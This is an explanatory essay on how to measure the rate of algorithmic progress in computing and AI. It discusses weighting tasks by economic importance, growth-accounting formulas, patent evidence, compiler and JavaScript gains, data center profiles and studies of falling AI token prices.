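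The losses may also be measured in different units. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the record may not correct for this. If the new method divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.91 to about 0.96. Left uncorrected, this would hide real progress after GPT-4, making the plateau look flatter than it was and exaggerating the later acceleration.

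The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the whole curve's shape might be a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase calls an artifact unlikely. Measuring the same models on several other texts, and reporting loss per character so that the choice of tokens does not matter, would do much to settle the question. Until then, the record is good evidence that newer OpenAI models predict OpenAI's code much better than older ones did, and weaker evidence about language in general.

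## Weighting algorithms by economic importance

OpenAI's losses describe only one company's code, and a rate for computing as a whole would have to cover far more tasks. An economic-importance filter is one way to choose and combine those tasks. It includes or weights them by what people spend on them or what the results are worth. It can raise or lower the measured rate, partly depending on the definition of "importance".

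### Four meanings of importance

A task can be important because people spend a lot of computing on it. Its cost share is the fraction of total computing cost that goes to it, which can differ greatly from how often people run it. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) uses as his baseline a person who needs 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers by hand and 80 seconds to multiply them. One of his speed formulas, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, assumes seven additions for every multiplication. With that mix, multiplication is an eighth of the operations but takes 80 of every 129 seconds, a cost share of 62%. Making addition ten times faster would make the whole job 1.5 times faster, while doing the same for multiplication would make it 2.3 times faster.

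Importance can also mean the value of the results. Sherry and Thompson cite an estimate by the delivery company UPS that vehicle tracking and better algorithms let its 55,000 trucks drive 85 million fewer miles a year and save $2.55 billion. If both figures cover one year, the saving is $30 a mile, which seems too high for driving costs alone. Even a small part of that saving could exceed the cost of the computing. Their other example is Netflix, which in 2018 could deliver the same video quality with a third of the bandwidth it had needed two years earlier. That saving is in network capacity, so a measure of computing costs would not include it.

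The value of making an algorithm faster can differ from the value of the algorithm itself. A payroll program may be essential to a company, but if it already finishes in a second, making it ten times faster is worth almost nothing. A forecast that takes 12 hours to compute is useless for a storm 10 hours away, but becomes valuable if it takes only two. The value of an accuracy gain also depends on the starting point. Grace suggests that one more percentage point makes translation software much more useful when it is already about 90% accurate than when it is about 30% accurate.

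Where nobody has recorded costs or values, researchers can rely on expert judgement, as Sherry and Thompson did by using textbooks. But a problem's place in a textbook does not show how much anyone spent on it.

Cost share is the right measure for estimating how much work a computing budget can do. It also gives the value of a small speedup if getting the result sooner has no value in itself. If a task costs $1 to compute and its result is worth $1 million, a 10% saving in computation is worth 10 cents.

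### Cut-offs and weights

A cut-off determines which tasks enter the sample, and a weight determines how much each one counts. The difference can be large. Suppose a company spends 60% of its computing budget on task A, 30% on B and 10% on C. Over one year, better methods make A 1.05 times as fast, B 1.4 times and C 11 times.

If the company's analyst keeps only tasks with a cost share of at least 20% and counts them equally, C is excluded and the geometric mean speedup is 1.21. With a 5% cut-off, all three tasks count equally and the mean is 2.53. Depending on the cut-off, C therefore has either no influence or the same influence as A, which costs six times as much. Weighting tasks by cost share avoids this jump.

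Cut-offs are common because an analyst needs to know only that a task is large enough, not exactly how large it is. The textbook sample uses a cut-off, as do Hernandez and Brown. But Hernandez and Brown chose AI tasks that had both heavy investment and widely agreed progress, so their sample cannot show whether investment by itself is associated with fast progress.

### The growth-accounting rule

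Economists face a similar problem when they combine productivity growth in many industries into one national figure. Their standard rule, which Charles Hulten published in 1978 and which builds on work by Evsey Domar, can be adapted to computing tasks:

overall rate ≈ s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here sᵢ is the cost share of task i and gᵢ is its yearly rate of improvement. If a task takes 30% of the budget and its method improves by 2% a year, it contributes 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate.

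In the original version, an industry's weight is its sales divided by GDP, which economists call its Domar weight. *Hulten's Theorem* (Mukoyama, 2021) gives a short proof. If an industry becomes 1% more productive, it can make 1% more output from the same inputs, and at market prices that extra output is worth 1% of the industry's sales. Companies will then move workers and materials around, but in a competitive economy these were already in their best uses, so small moves add almost nothing.

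Domar weights can add up to more than one because some industries sell to others, and algorithms similarly use one another. Integer-programming solvers spend much of their time on linear programs. If 40% of a company's computing goes to integer programs, and three quarters of that goes to the linear programs inside them, the weights are 40% for integer programming and 30% for linear programming. These weights are correct if the rate for integer programming covers only improvements in how the solver uses linear programs. If that rate also includes speedups in solving the linear programs themselves, the analyst counts those speedups twice.

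The rule assumes that prices reflect costs. David Baqaee explains in EconomicDynamics (2021) that it fails in economies with monopoly profits and other distortions. In those economies, spending on an input doesn't measure how much it contributes, and moving resources between companies can matter even when the change is small. If a cloud company sells one kind of computing at cost and another at three times its cost, the more profitable kind makes up a larger share of customers' bills than of the resources used.

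A more serious limitation for algorithms is that the rule is exact only for small changes. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2017) compare Walmart with electricity production. Each had sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so the rule gives them equal importance, but a large loss of electricity would do much more damage. The rule is also inexact for large gains, and a new algorithm can make a task a thousand times faster in a single step.

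### Three tasks, several rates

The company's three tasks show how much the formula matters. The table combines their speedups of 1.05, 1.4 and 11 in four ways.

| Method | Calculation | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (1.05 + 1.4 + 11) ÷ 3 | 4.5 times |
| Median | Middle value | 1.4 times |
| Geometric mean weighted by cost share | 1.05^0.6 × 1.4^0.3 × 11^0.1 | 1.45 times |
| Fixed basket | 100 ÷ (60/1.05 + 30/1.4 + 10/11) | 1.26 times |

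The plain mean is so high because of C, on which the company spends least. The weighted geometric mean applies Hulten's rule to the logarithms of the speedups. The fixed basket measures the total cost of running exactly the same work as before. Grace's equal-time weighting of SAT instances also used a fixed basket, which gave every instance the same initial running time.

Only the fixed basket shows how much the company would save if its workload did not change. The table covers a second year of that workload, with each task improving at the same rate as in the first.

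| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of A | 60 | 57.1 | 54.4 |
| Cost of B | 30 | 21.4 | 15.3 |
| Cost of C | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total | 100 | 79.5 | 69.8 |
| Gain during the year | | 1.26 times | 1.14 times |

Progress appears to slow from 26% to 14% a year, although no task's rate of improvement has fallen. By the end of the second year, A makes up 78% of the cost, and the overall gain will keep falling towards A's own 5%. C can contribute almost nothing more. Even if its cost had fallen to zero in the first year, that year's overall gain would have been 27% instead of 26%.

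These differences compound. After ten years at the same speedups, the company would need 2.6 times less computing to do its original work, but compounding the weighted geometric mean over the same period would give a 40-fold gain.

### What users do with cheaper computing

Either of those two results can be correct, depending on how the company responds when a task gets cheaper. The fixed basket is correct if the company runs each task exactly as often as before. The geometric mean is correct if the company always spends the same fraction of its budget on each task, which means running C much more often as it gets cheaper.

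Economists describe such responses with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task's cost halves relative to another's, people use it 2^σ times as much relative to the other. In the standard model with a constant σ, the overall gain from speedups f₁, f₂, … is

(s₁f₁^(σ−1) + s₂f₂^(σ−1) + …)^(1/(σ−1)).

Setting σ to 0 gives the fixed basket, and letting it approach 1 gives the weighted geometric mean. The table also includes a case where users shift much of their spending to whatever has become cheaper.

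| σ | Gain in year one | Gain in year two | C's cost share after year one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 times | 1.14 times | 1% |
| 1 | 1.45 times | 1.45 times | 10% |
| 2 | 2.15 times | 6.2 times | 51% |

The same speedups can therefore make overall progress appear to slow, hold steady or accelerate. When σ is 2, the fastest-improving task comes to take up almost all of the budget, and the overall rate approaches 11-fold per year.

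There is some evidence about σ for broad industries, but little for algorithms. In the published version of their paper, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) use 0.9 for consumers' choices between industries' products and nearly zero for companies' choices between materials. In the earlier version, they note that products of competing firms in the same industry usually replace one another more easily. By analogy, σ is probably low between tasks with different purposes, such as payroll and route planning, and high between two ways of doing the same job. If a company can plan routes with either exact optimization or a trained AI model, making one much cheaper may shift most of its spending to that method.

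### Why important tasks might improve faster

People have more reason to improve a method when many customers would pay for the improvement. The economist Jacob Schmookler developed this argument for inventions in general. He thought that many people can invent and that they work on whatever looks profitable. A larger market offers more profit and gives more people the chance to notice problems that need solving.

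Schmookler tested this on up to 23 US industries with patents from about 1936 to 1950. Industries that invested more in equipment also had more patents for the kinds of equipment they used. Differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92% of the variation in patents, and the two rose almost in proportion.

In a later test, *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) found a weaker connection between demand and invention. Four students read patents granted to 443 large US companies and recorded which industries would use each invention. Investment explained 54% of the variation in equipment patents across 245 manufacturing industries, but measures of demand explained only 15 to 20% of the variation in patents on industrial materials. In a logarithmic version of the analysis, an industry with twice the investment had about 61% more equipment patents, so industries with more investment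 had fewer of these patents per dollar invested.

Important inventions follow demand, as minor patents do. *Schemes of Practical Utility*, a study of prominent US inventors from 1790 to 1865, found that important inventions were strongly associated with the extent of markets. Many of these inventors lived in southern New England and New York, where cheap transport had helped commerce grow.

This evidence makes it likely that valuable computing tasks attract more research, but a patent count does not measure how much each invention improves a method. Sustaining the same rate of progress may also require more research over time. Hernandez and Brown quote a finding that the number of researchers needed to double chip density every two years had grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. So a task that attracts twice as many researchers may not improve twice as fast.

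Another reason to expect faster progress is that large businesses often have large datasets, on which better algorithms usually save more. This argument does not apply to every expensive task, because a company can also spend a lot by running an algorithm on small instances billions of times.

A filter based on actual use would also include practical improvements that worst-case step counts leave out, such as those in integer programming. If companies spend heavily on such problems, replacing the theoretical improvement rate of zero with the measured rate would raise the average.

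### Why important tasks might improve more slowly

Researchers have often worked longest on the most useful tasks, so they may already have found most of the possible improvements. The best sorting methods, for example, already use close to the minimum number of comparisons.

Sherry and Thompson found that just under half of their algorithm families have hardly improved. They suggest that some of these problems received little attention, some already had the best possible algorithm, and others remained intractable at the sizes studied. The effect of selecting for economic importance depends partly on which of these reasons applies. Removing neglected problems that nobody uses would raise the average rate, while giving extra weight to a heavily used problem that already has an optimal algorithm would lower it.

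Strong demand cannot make up for a lack of promising ideas. Scherer studied both the industries that produced inventions and those that used them. An industry's sales alone explained 24% of the variation in how many patents it produced. When he also grouped industries by the richness of their technical knowledge, he could explain 81%. An extra million dollars of sales was associated with about eight times as many additional patents in electronics as in industries based on mechanical technology. Spending on a task is therefore a poor guide to its rate of improvement unless one also knows how much its methods can be improved.

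A filter should also exclude theoretical gains that nobody uses, such as those from most of the fast methods for matrix multiplication. Including them causes a larger error when the task has a large weight. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, so combining AI's large cost share with the theoretical rate of improvement would count savings that users never received. To avoid this, an analyst has to measure the rate and the cost share on the same programs.

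Businesses also want more from software than speed. Grace notes that developers try to make algorithms general, easy to maintain and easy to use, and sometimes give up speed to do so. This may not slow the rate of improvement. If the reliable version of a program always takes twice as long as the fastest experimental one, both improve at the same rate. The measured rate falls only if that ratio grows over time, or if companies take longer and longer to adopt new methods.

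These arguments leave it unclear whether weighting algorithms by economic importance raises or lowers the estimated rate of improvement. Strong demand is more likely to speed up progress in young methods with plenty of room to improve, while an old method near its limit can have a large cost share and hardly improve.

### When speedups create importance

Economic importance can be a result of algorithmic progress as well as a cause of it. If a better algorithm makes a task cheap enough for many new users, total spending on the task may rise even though each run costs less. Selecting tasks by how much people later spend on them will therefore favor tasks that improved quickly, even if spending had no effect on research.

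AI is probably an example. AlexNet succeeded in 2012, before much of the growth in commercial AI. Hernandez and Brown cite figures showing that private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion that year to $40 billion in 2018. An analyst who chose tasks by their importance in 2018 would be more likely to include image recognition because it had already improved. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that heavily funded problems may tend to be those where researchers are making progress, and suggest that an ideal measure might instead cover the questions people consider most important.

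Scherer's patent data show how hard it is to tell whether investment leads to invention or the reverse. He expected patents to follow investment after a delay, as Schmookler had found, but they correlated most closely with investment at about the time of the invention. Scherer suggests that this could be chance, or that inventors anticipated demand. Investment could also have risen because companies expected better equipment.

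Weighting tasks by their final cost shares can also favor those that improved least. If users have no reason to run a task more often, a large speedup shrinks its cost share, as happened to C in the fixed basket. Present-day spending therefore favors fast-improving tasks only where use grows by a larger factor than the cost per run falls. A measure based on the value of results is more likely to favor fast-improving tasks, because cheaper computing usually leads people to do more of a valuable task.

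### Weights from the start or the end

An analyst can fix the weights at the start of the period to avoid selecting tasks by their later success. On the same principle, Grace prefers assessments planned before the results are known. Fixing the weights does not remove all selection, because tasks that were important at the start may have become so through earlier progress. But the progress being measured can no longer determine the weights, unless people had anticipated it.

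Starting weights become outdated as spending changes. The next table shows the first-year gain for the three tasks, calculated as a geometric mean with different cost shares. The last column gives the exact gain from the model.

| Users' response | Starting shares | Final shares | Average of both | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same work (σ = 0) | 1.45 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Shift to cheaper tasks (σ = 2) | 1.45 | 3.69 | 2.31 | 2.15 |

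Starting weights give too high a rate in one case and too low a rate in the other, while final weights err in the opposite direction each time. Averaging the two sets of weights gives a rate much closer to the true one. Leo Törnqvist proposed this kind of average in 1936, and Baqaee and Farhi prove that it captures both the effect of the initial shares and the main effect of changes in them.

The choice of weights matters in real data. Baqaee and Farhi calculated US productivity growth from 1948 to 2014 using the same productivity figures for each industry but different weights. Growth was 87% with the 1948 weights and 68% with weights updated every year. Averaging the first and last weights gave a result much closer to 68%.

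Updating the weights lowered the result because slow-improving industries took a growing share of spending, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, found that between 1948 and 2001, industries with little technological progress had clearly rising prices and falling output relative to others. Their share of spending can still rise if their prices rise faster than their output falls. Nordhaus (2002) calculated productivity growth with fixed weights and reported the effect of changing shares separately. Doing the same for algorithms would show whether a lower overall rate came from slower research or from a change in what people compute.

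Another problem with starting weights is that a task nobody can yet afford has a cost share of zero. Economists handle this with a reservation price, the price at which the first customer would start to buy. If a calculation is worth $100 to its only potential user, and better algorithms cut its cost from $20,000 to $50, the computation needed falls 400-fold. But the user benefits only from the last twofold reduction, from $100 to $50, so a measure of economic progress should count a twofold improvement.

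### Missing records of what computers do

Nordhaus describes an ideal index of computing that would follow a changing mix of tasks, from addition to flight simulation and DNA sequencing, and weight each by its price and quantity. New tasks would enter at their reservation prices. He could not build the index because there was "virtually no information" on how important different applications had been or what each had cost.

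Nordhaus combined several measures of computer speed, each based on the tasks of its time. These were mostly addition for the early machines, then standard mixes of instructions, and finally test programs. He estimated that the price of a unit of computing power fell by about 52% a year between the 1980s and the 1990s. Earlier studies, many of them based on the prices of components such as memory, had found falls of 15 to 45% a year. Nordhaus did not account for the cost or productivity of software, so his figure isn't a rate of algorithmic progress. But it shows that measuring completed tasks can give a very different result from measuring the parts of a machine.

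Nordhaus points out that even in SPEC2000, the modern suite of test programs he used, scores were not weighted by each application's importance to the economy. The suite included chess, word processing, face recognition and the design of nuclear accelerators. Sherry and Thompson took their measure of hardware progress from the same family of benchmarks, so in their comparison of algorithms with hardware, neither is weighted by economic importance.

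The choice of tasks can even change which machine is faster. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan took 120. In multiplication and division, the two were about equal. An accountant who mostly added and was as skilled as the champion would have had good reason to choose the abacus.

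In Nordhaus's view, analysts came closest to the ideal index in the era of mainframe computers, when they used computer centers' records to find how often machines carried out each type of instruction and weighted speeds accordingly. Cloud companies' usage records could supply similar weights for today's algorithms, but only if they showed the task as well as the machine and the time used.

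## Measured progress on economically important tasks

No published study weights a broad set of algorithms by what people spend on them. Partial evidence comes from a few valuable applications, from heavily used software such as compilers, and from the market for AI services, where prices and some usage records are public.

### Games and valuable applications

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared chess and Go with three applications they considered economically important: weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy. For each area, they collected records of how well systems performed and how much computing power they used, then fitted a line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power.

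| Area | Gain from ten times more computing | Yearly growth in computing used | Variation explained by computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 38% | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 95% | 49% |
| Weather | One third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 51% | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy score | 145% | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 70% | 85% |

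The range for weather reflects how far ahead the forecast is, since computing power explains 94% of the variation at three days and 73% at seven. All other factors together therefore explain 6 to 27% of the variation in the three valuable applications, 12% in chess and 51% in Go. If these remaining shares measured algorithmic progress, selecting for economic importance would not increase the contribution of algorithms, and would reduce it compared with Go.

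But the remainder can understate the contribution of algorithms. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency both double every year, and each doubling adds 50 points to a score. The score rises by 100 points a year. A line relating the score to computing power alone will fit perfectly, and computing will seem to explain 100% of the variation, although algorithms produced half the gain. This may be why computing explains so much in chess, where hippke, testing on fixed hardware, attributed 50 to 70% of Stockfish's improvement to software. Thompson and colleagues also measured computing for chess in positions examined per second, which a programmer can increase by writing faster code.

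Estimates can also understate the contribution of computing power. In Go, computing power grew by 95% a year after 1990. At 246 Elo points per tenfold increase, that predicts a rise of 71 points a year, compared with an actual average of 84 since the 1970s. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that computing accounts for much more than 49% of the rise. The 49% figure is low partly because programs with similar computing power differed greatly in strength.

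Thompson and colleagues say that computing's share also implicitly includes the algorithmic progress needed to use the added computing power. Oil companies, for example, could not get three-dimensional models of underground rock just by running their two-dimensional ones on a bigger computer. Weather observations also improved, but the analysis has no separate term for them. Forecasters now draw on more than 10,000 surface stations and 230 satellites.

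The oil result is especially hard to interpret. Drilling gets harder as companies use up the easier sites, and BP's success rate at a given level of computing fell by 14 percentage points a year. Thompson and colleagues removed this time trend before calculating the 85%, which would also have removed any steady improvement in seismic algorithms. They had planned to study four companies but were left with only BP, because two had too few data points and they did not trust the data for Chevron, whose success rate often jumped between 0 and 100% from one year to the next.

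A review of about 200 papers on protein folding found usable computing figures for only five programs. The 87% figure is therefore weak evidence, even though those programs span a 100,000-fold range in computing power.

The US weather agency, NOAA, tests whether a forecast improves when its computers run for two hours instead of one, and uses the results to justify buying faster machines. Such tests are good evidence that more computing improves forecasts, but the regression does not show how much of the past improvement came from computing alone.

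### Weather and protein prediction with AI

The weather data end in 2017, before machine learning changed the field. Conventional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve physical equations for each one. Doubling the resolution takes about eight times as much computation. AI models instead learn how the atmosphere tends to change from decades of past weather.

In December 2025 NOAA began running a global AI model that uses up to 99.7% less computing per forecast than its conventional counterpart, a reduction of up to about 330-fold. NOAA reported that the model predicts hurricane tracks better but hurricane intensity worse, so the computing saved at a given accuracy depends on which forecast a user needs. The figure also excludes the computing needed to train the model and to produce the records of past weather it learned from. Even so, the reduction is far larger than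 a regression on the earlier data would have predicted. Adding a system that is about as accurate but uses a few hundred times less computing would weaken the correlation that Thompson and colleagues found.

The protein-folding data already include the AI breakthrough, because two of the five programs are versions of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 scored about 92 out of 100 in a 2020 contest that had challenged researchers for decades. It combined a new network design, a lot of computing and training data of about 170,000 known protein structures. All three set it apart from older programs, but fitting a line to the five data points attributes the whole improvement to computing.

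### Compilers and JavaScript engines

A compiler translates the code a programmer writes into instructions a processor can run. Almost all software passes through one, so a better compiler can speed up a large share of the world's computing. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting made a rough estimate of how fast compilers had improved. He assumed that turning on all of a modern compiler's optimizations made typical programs about four times faster, and that researchers had worked on such optimizations for about 36 years. On those assumptions, compiler optimizations doubled program speed every 18 years, a gain of 3.9% a year.

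Proebsting's estimate is a deliberately provocative rough calculation, and a modern compiler with its optimizations turned off is a poor substitute for an old one. The first Fortran compiler, released in 1957, already produced well-optimized code, so the true improvement since then may be smaller than fourfold. The estimate also leaves out a benefit to programmers, who can write in more convenient languages because the compiler recovers much of the speed those languages would otherwise lose.

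JavaScript engines, which run the programs inside web pages, improved much faster. Chrome 21, released in July 2012, ran one standard set of tests 134 times as fast as Phoenix 0.1, the 2002 forerunner of Firefox, on the same hardware. Speed grew by about 65% a year, so the running time halved about every 17 months. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft were competing to make web applications faster.

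The benchmark probably exaggerates the gain for users here too. Google's engine developers wrote the tests, and rival developers also tuned their engines to them. In 2017 Google retired a later version of the suite because further tuning for it did little to speed up real web pages and sometimes slowed them down. A page's loading time also depends on the network and how quickly the browser draws the page.

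Compilers and JavaScript engines are both economically important, but their measured rates of improvement differ by a factor of about 16. Compilers were already mature when Proebsting made his estimate. Early JavaScript engines interpreted programs step by step, and much of their later improvement came from adopting methods that other languages already used, such as compiling code while it runs. Without so many existing methods to adopt, demand would not have produced improvement of 65% a year.

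### Weights from data centers

To combine rates like these, an analyst needs to know how much computing goes to each task. Data center profilers supply some of this information by interrupting running machines at intervals and recording which piece of code each one is executing. A piece of code's share of these samples is an estimate of its share of processor time.

Svilen Kanev and colleagues published such a profile of Google's data centers in 2015, based on more than 20,000 machines and three years of data. No single application dominated, and the 50 busiest programs used only about 60% of processor time. But many programs spent time on the same basic operations, such as compressing data, copying it, allocating memory and packing messages to send between machines. These operations accounted for up to almost 30% of processor time. Compression was about a quarter of that, or around 7% of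 all processor time.

Under the growth-accounting rule, a 10% yearly improvement in compression would add about 0.7 percentage points to the overall rate. Compilers affect nearly all the code in the profile, so a yearly improvement of only 4% would add almost 4 points. JavaScript engines in browsers would add almost nothing because they run on users' devices. An index of all computing would need weights for those devices too.

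These profiles are a better source of weights than textbooks, but Kanev and colleagues covered only one company's general-purpose processors, before spending on AI chips took off. They also recorded shares of time, not rates of progress. Nobody has yet matched such shares with measured improvements in the same operations over a long period.

### AlphaEvolve and small speedups

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that a rule AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. A poor assignment can fill a machine's memory while leaving processors idle.

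The scheduling rule's 0.7% gain would be worth $70 million a year to a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, though a textbook catalogue would not record it. Compression accounts for 7% of Google's computing, so Google would have to cut the computation that compression needs by a tenth to save as much. The scheduling rule lets the same machines finish more jobs, but it is not algorithmic progress on those jobs because it does not reduce the computation in any one of them.

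AlphaEvolve also made a piece of code for multiplying matrices 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Code that runs 23% faster takes 18.7% less time, so this code must originally have taken about 5% of the training time (1% ÷ 18.7%). Someone who assumed the speedup applied to all of training would overestimate the time saved about 19-fold.

The same system found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method takes. A count of computing steps would include a theoretical record like this, but the savings Google reported came from the scheduling rule and from faster code for its own chips.

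### The price of a fixed level of AI performance

AI services give the best view of what buyers pay, because developers who build on a language model usually pay for each token it reads or writes, and sellers post these prices. The record is still incomplete. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) chose not to publish a series of token prices in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a collection of economic indicators from the Federal Reserve. They explain that pricing is largely proprietary, large customers may have private contracts, and posted prices include the sellers' markups.

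Most studies fix a level of performance and track the lowest price at which anyone sells it. Epoch AI did this in 2025 for six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. Across all the performance levels Epoch AI tracked, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year. The study covered April 2023 to March 2025, and the fastest declines came in the last year of that period, so it was unclear whether they would continue.

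These are prices per token, and newer models often use more tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold and a reasoning model writes five times as many tokens to answer the same question, the answer is only half as expensive as before. *The Price of Progress* therefore multiplies each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. The researchers then fitted

log(price) = a + b · logit(score) + c · t,

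where t is the date in years. The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, so a rise from 98 to 99% counts for more than one from 50 to 51%. The coefficient c gives the yearly change in the price of a fixed score.

From April 2024 to November 2025, that price fell about 5-fold per year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and about 12-fold per year on a set of competition mathematics problems. It fell 4.7-fold per year on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the three to paid work, but its estimate is the least certain. That estimate is based on 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall per year to a rise of nearly 50% per year.

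The rate also depends on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold per year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. If buyers initially split their spending equally between the two, a geometric mean weighted by cost share gives an overall fall of 7.3-fold per year. But the bill for buyers who keep running the same work falls only 3.2-fold, because the tasks that are getting cheaper slowly soon make up most of it.

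In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold per year. This newer estimate tracks the cost of completed tasks since 2023 and allows for different models, reasoning settings and token limits.

### Separating algorithms from hardware and competition

A price can fall because a model needs less computation, because computation gets cheaper, or because sellers accept a smaller profit. *The Price of Progress* separates these causes by tracking open-weight models, which sellers should price close to cost, and then dividing the annual factor by which prices fell by 1.43 to account for hardware prices falling about 30% a year.

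The next table applies this method to two benchmarks. The contribution of competition is the fall for all models divided by the fall for open-weight models.

| | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly fall in price | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Competition | 1.15-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Hardware | 1.43-fold | 1.43-fold |
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Algorithms' share of the logarithm of the total | 70% | 48% |

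The two algorithmic rates agree closely even though the total falls differ by a factor of two. Their agreement is some support for the method, but the 90% intervals are wide (1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9). Tadepalli uses the science-question figure as the main estimate of efficiency progress, but notes that it comes from a small set of open models over a short period.

"Algorithms" here means everything left after the other two factors, including better training data, imitation of larger models, and more efficient software for serving many users at once. The assumption that open-weight prices track costs may also be wrong. If sellers had large margins in 2024 and cut them as rivals arrived, the method would count part of that cut as technical progress. Competition among sellers of open-weight models was clearly increasing. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*,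 found that the number of companies running models for customers on the marketplace OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 in about a year, mostly because of newcomers offering open-weight models.

The total capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the raw computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. By this rough comparison, agent capacity per unit of raw computing capacity rose about 1.8-fold. Better software could explain part of that increase, but so could faster memory and better connections between chips.

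### Best-value models and all models

The main results in *The Price of Progress* already include a kind of economic filter. They exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, on the grounds that a buyer who wants the best value would not choose it. The paper also reports results for all models, so readers can see the filter's effect.

| Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | All models | Best-value models |
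|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 3.8-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Competition mathematics | 7.0-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Software bugs | 1.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Science questions, open-weight, hardware removed | 0.85-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Competition mathematics, open-weight, hardware removed | 1.9-fold | 3.3-fold |

The filter raises the rate in every row. It most affects the estimate of algorithmic progress on science questions, which becomes nearly four times as high. Without the filter, that estimate is a factor of 0.85, meaning that the price rose by 18% a year after removing the effect of hardware, although the 90% interval, 0.43 to 1.7, also allows for a fall. The estimate of about 3-fold per year therefore depends on looking only at the best-value models.

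There is a good reason to keep a new model in the sample only if it is cheaper than older models with the same score. Companies design some models for speed, or for skills that these benchmarks do not test, and such models can look overpriced on any one test. But as with MIRI's catch-up estimate, this filter produces some of the price decline by itself. The researchers also left out cases in which a model's price rose, usually because a cheap seller had stopped offering an old model. That choice is defensible, but it also makes the estimated decline faster.

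Buyers do not follow the filter's rule very closely either. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet accounted for less than 30% of the tokens used on OpenRouter. Buyers evidently care about qualities that the benchmarks don't measure, so a filter based on actual purchases could give a different rate of progress.

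### Prices across the whole market

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index that covers the whole range of models on sale. The simplest such index, which follows each model's own price, misses most of the progress because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. If a company keeps selling its old model at $2 per million tokens and introduces a much better one at the same price, no model has become cheaper, but buyers get more for their money.

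Zhu therefore used a hedonic index, the method statisticians use for computers and other products that keep improving. A regression relates prices to quality and includes a separate term for each month, and these terms show how the price of a fixed level of quality changes. To measure quality, Zhu fitted a common capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores, much as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did.

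From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10 to 59%. The index based on each model's own price fell by only 7%. The price for a given capability fell in steps when new models appeared, and February and September 2025 together account for half the fall. From January to July 2026 there was no clear fall.

A 40% annual fall in price is a 1.7-fold decline, far slower than the 5- to 12-fold in *The Price of Progress* or Epoch AI's 13-fold. The gap arises partly because Zhu's data include the months of 2026 when prices were flat, and partly because Zhu's index gives no special weight to the cheapest model at each capability level. But even when Zhu followed only the cheapest sufficiently capable models, the price fell 1.6- or 2.3-fold per year, depending on the capability required. If hardware got 30% cheaper each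 year during this period, algorithms and changes in profit margins account for only about 1.2-fold of the 1.7-fold fall.

The result also depends on how Zhu measured capability. Six of the ten main benchmarks showed signs that models might have trained on the test questions. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the yearly fall in one version of the price index from 59% to 32%, because the index depends on how far apart the models are in capability as well as on their order.

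Buyers care about the price of a completed task, and Zhu found no statistically clear fall in that price after adjusting for quality. This does not refute Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate, because Zhu had token counts from only one point in 2026 and had to assume that each model had always used the same number of tokens. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

### Weighting models by use

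Zhu calculated the index with and without weights for 56 models with usage records from 2025. The price of a given capability fell 7-fold per year when every model counted equally and 21-fold per year when each model counted in proportion to the tokens people bought. Weighting by tokens bought therefore tripled the measured rate, in the most direct available test of how selecting for economic importance affects such rates in AI.

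The 95% intervals are wide, at 2.9- to 16-fold without weights and 5.5- to 58-fold with them, and they overlap heavily. All the records come from OpenRouter, where programming accounts for nearly half of recent use and many customers are small companies building apps. The fall is also much faster for these 56 models than for Zhu's full sample, so they are not typical of the market.

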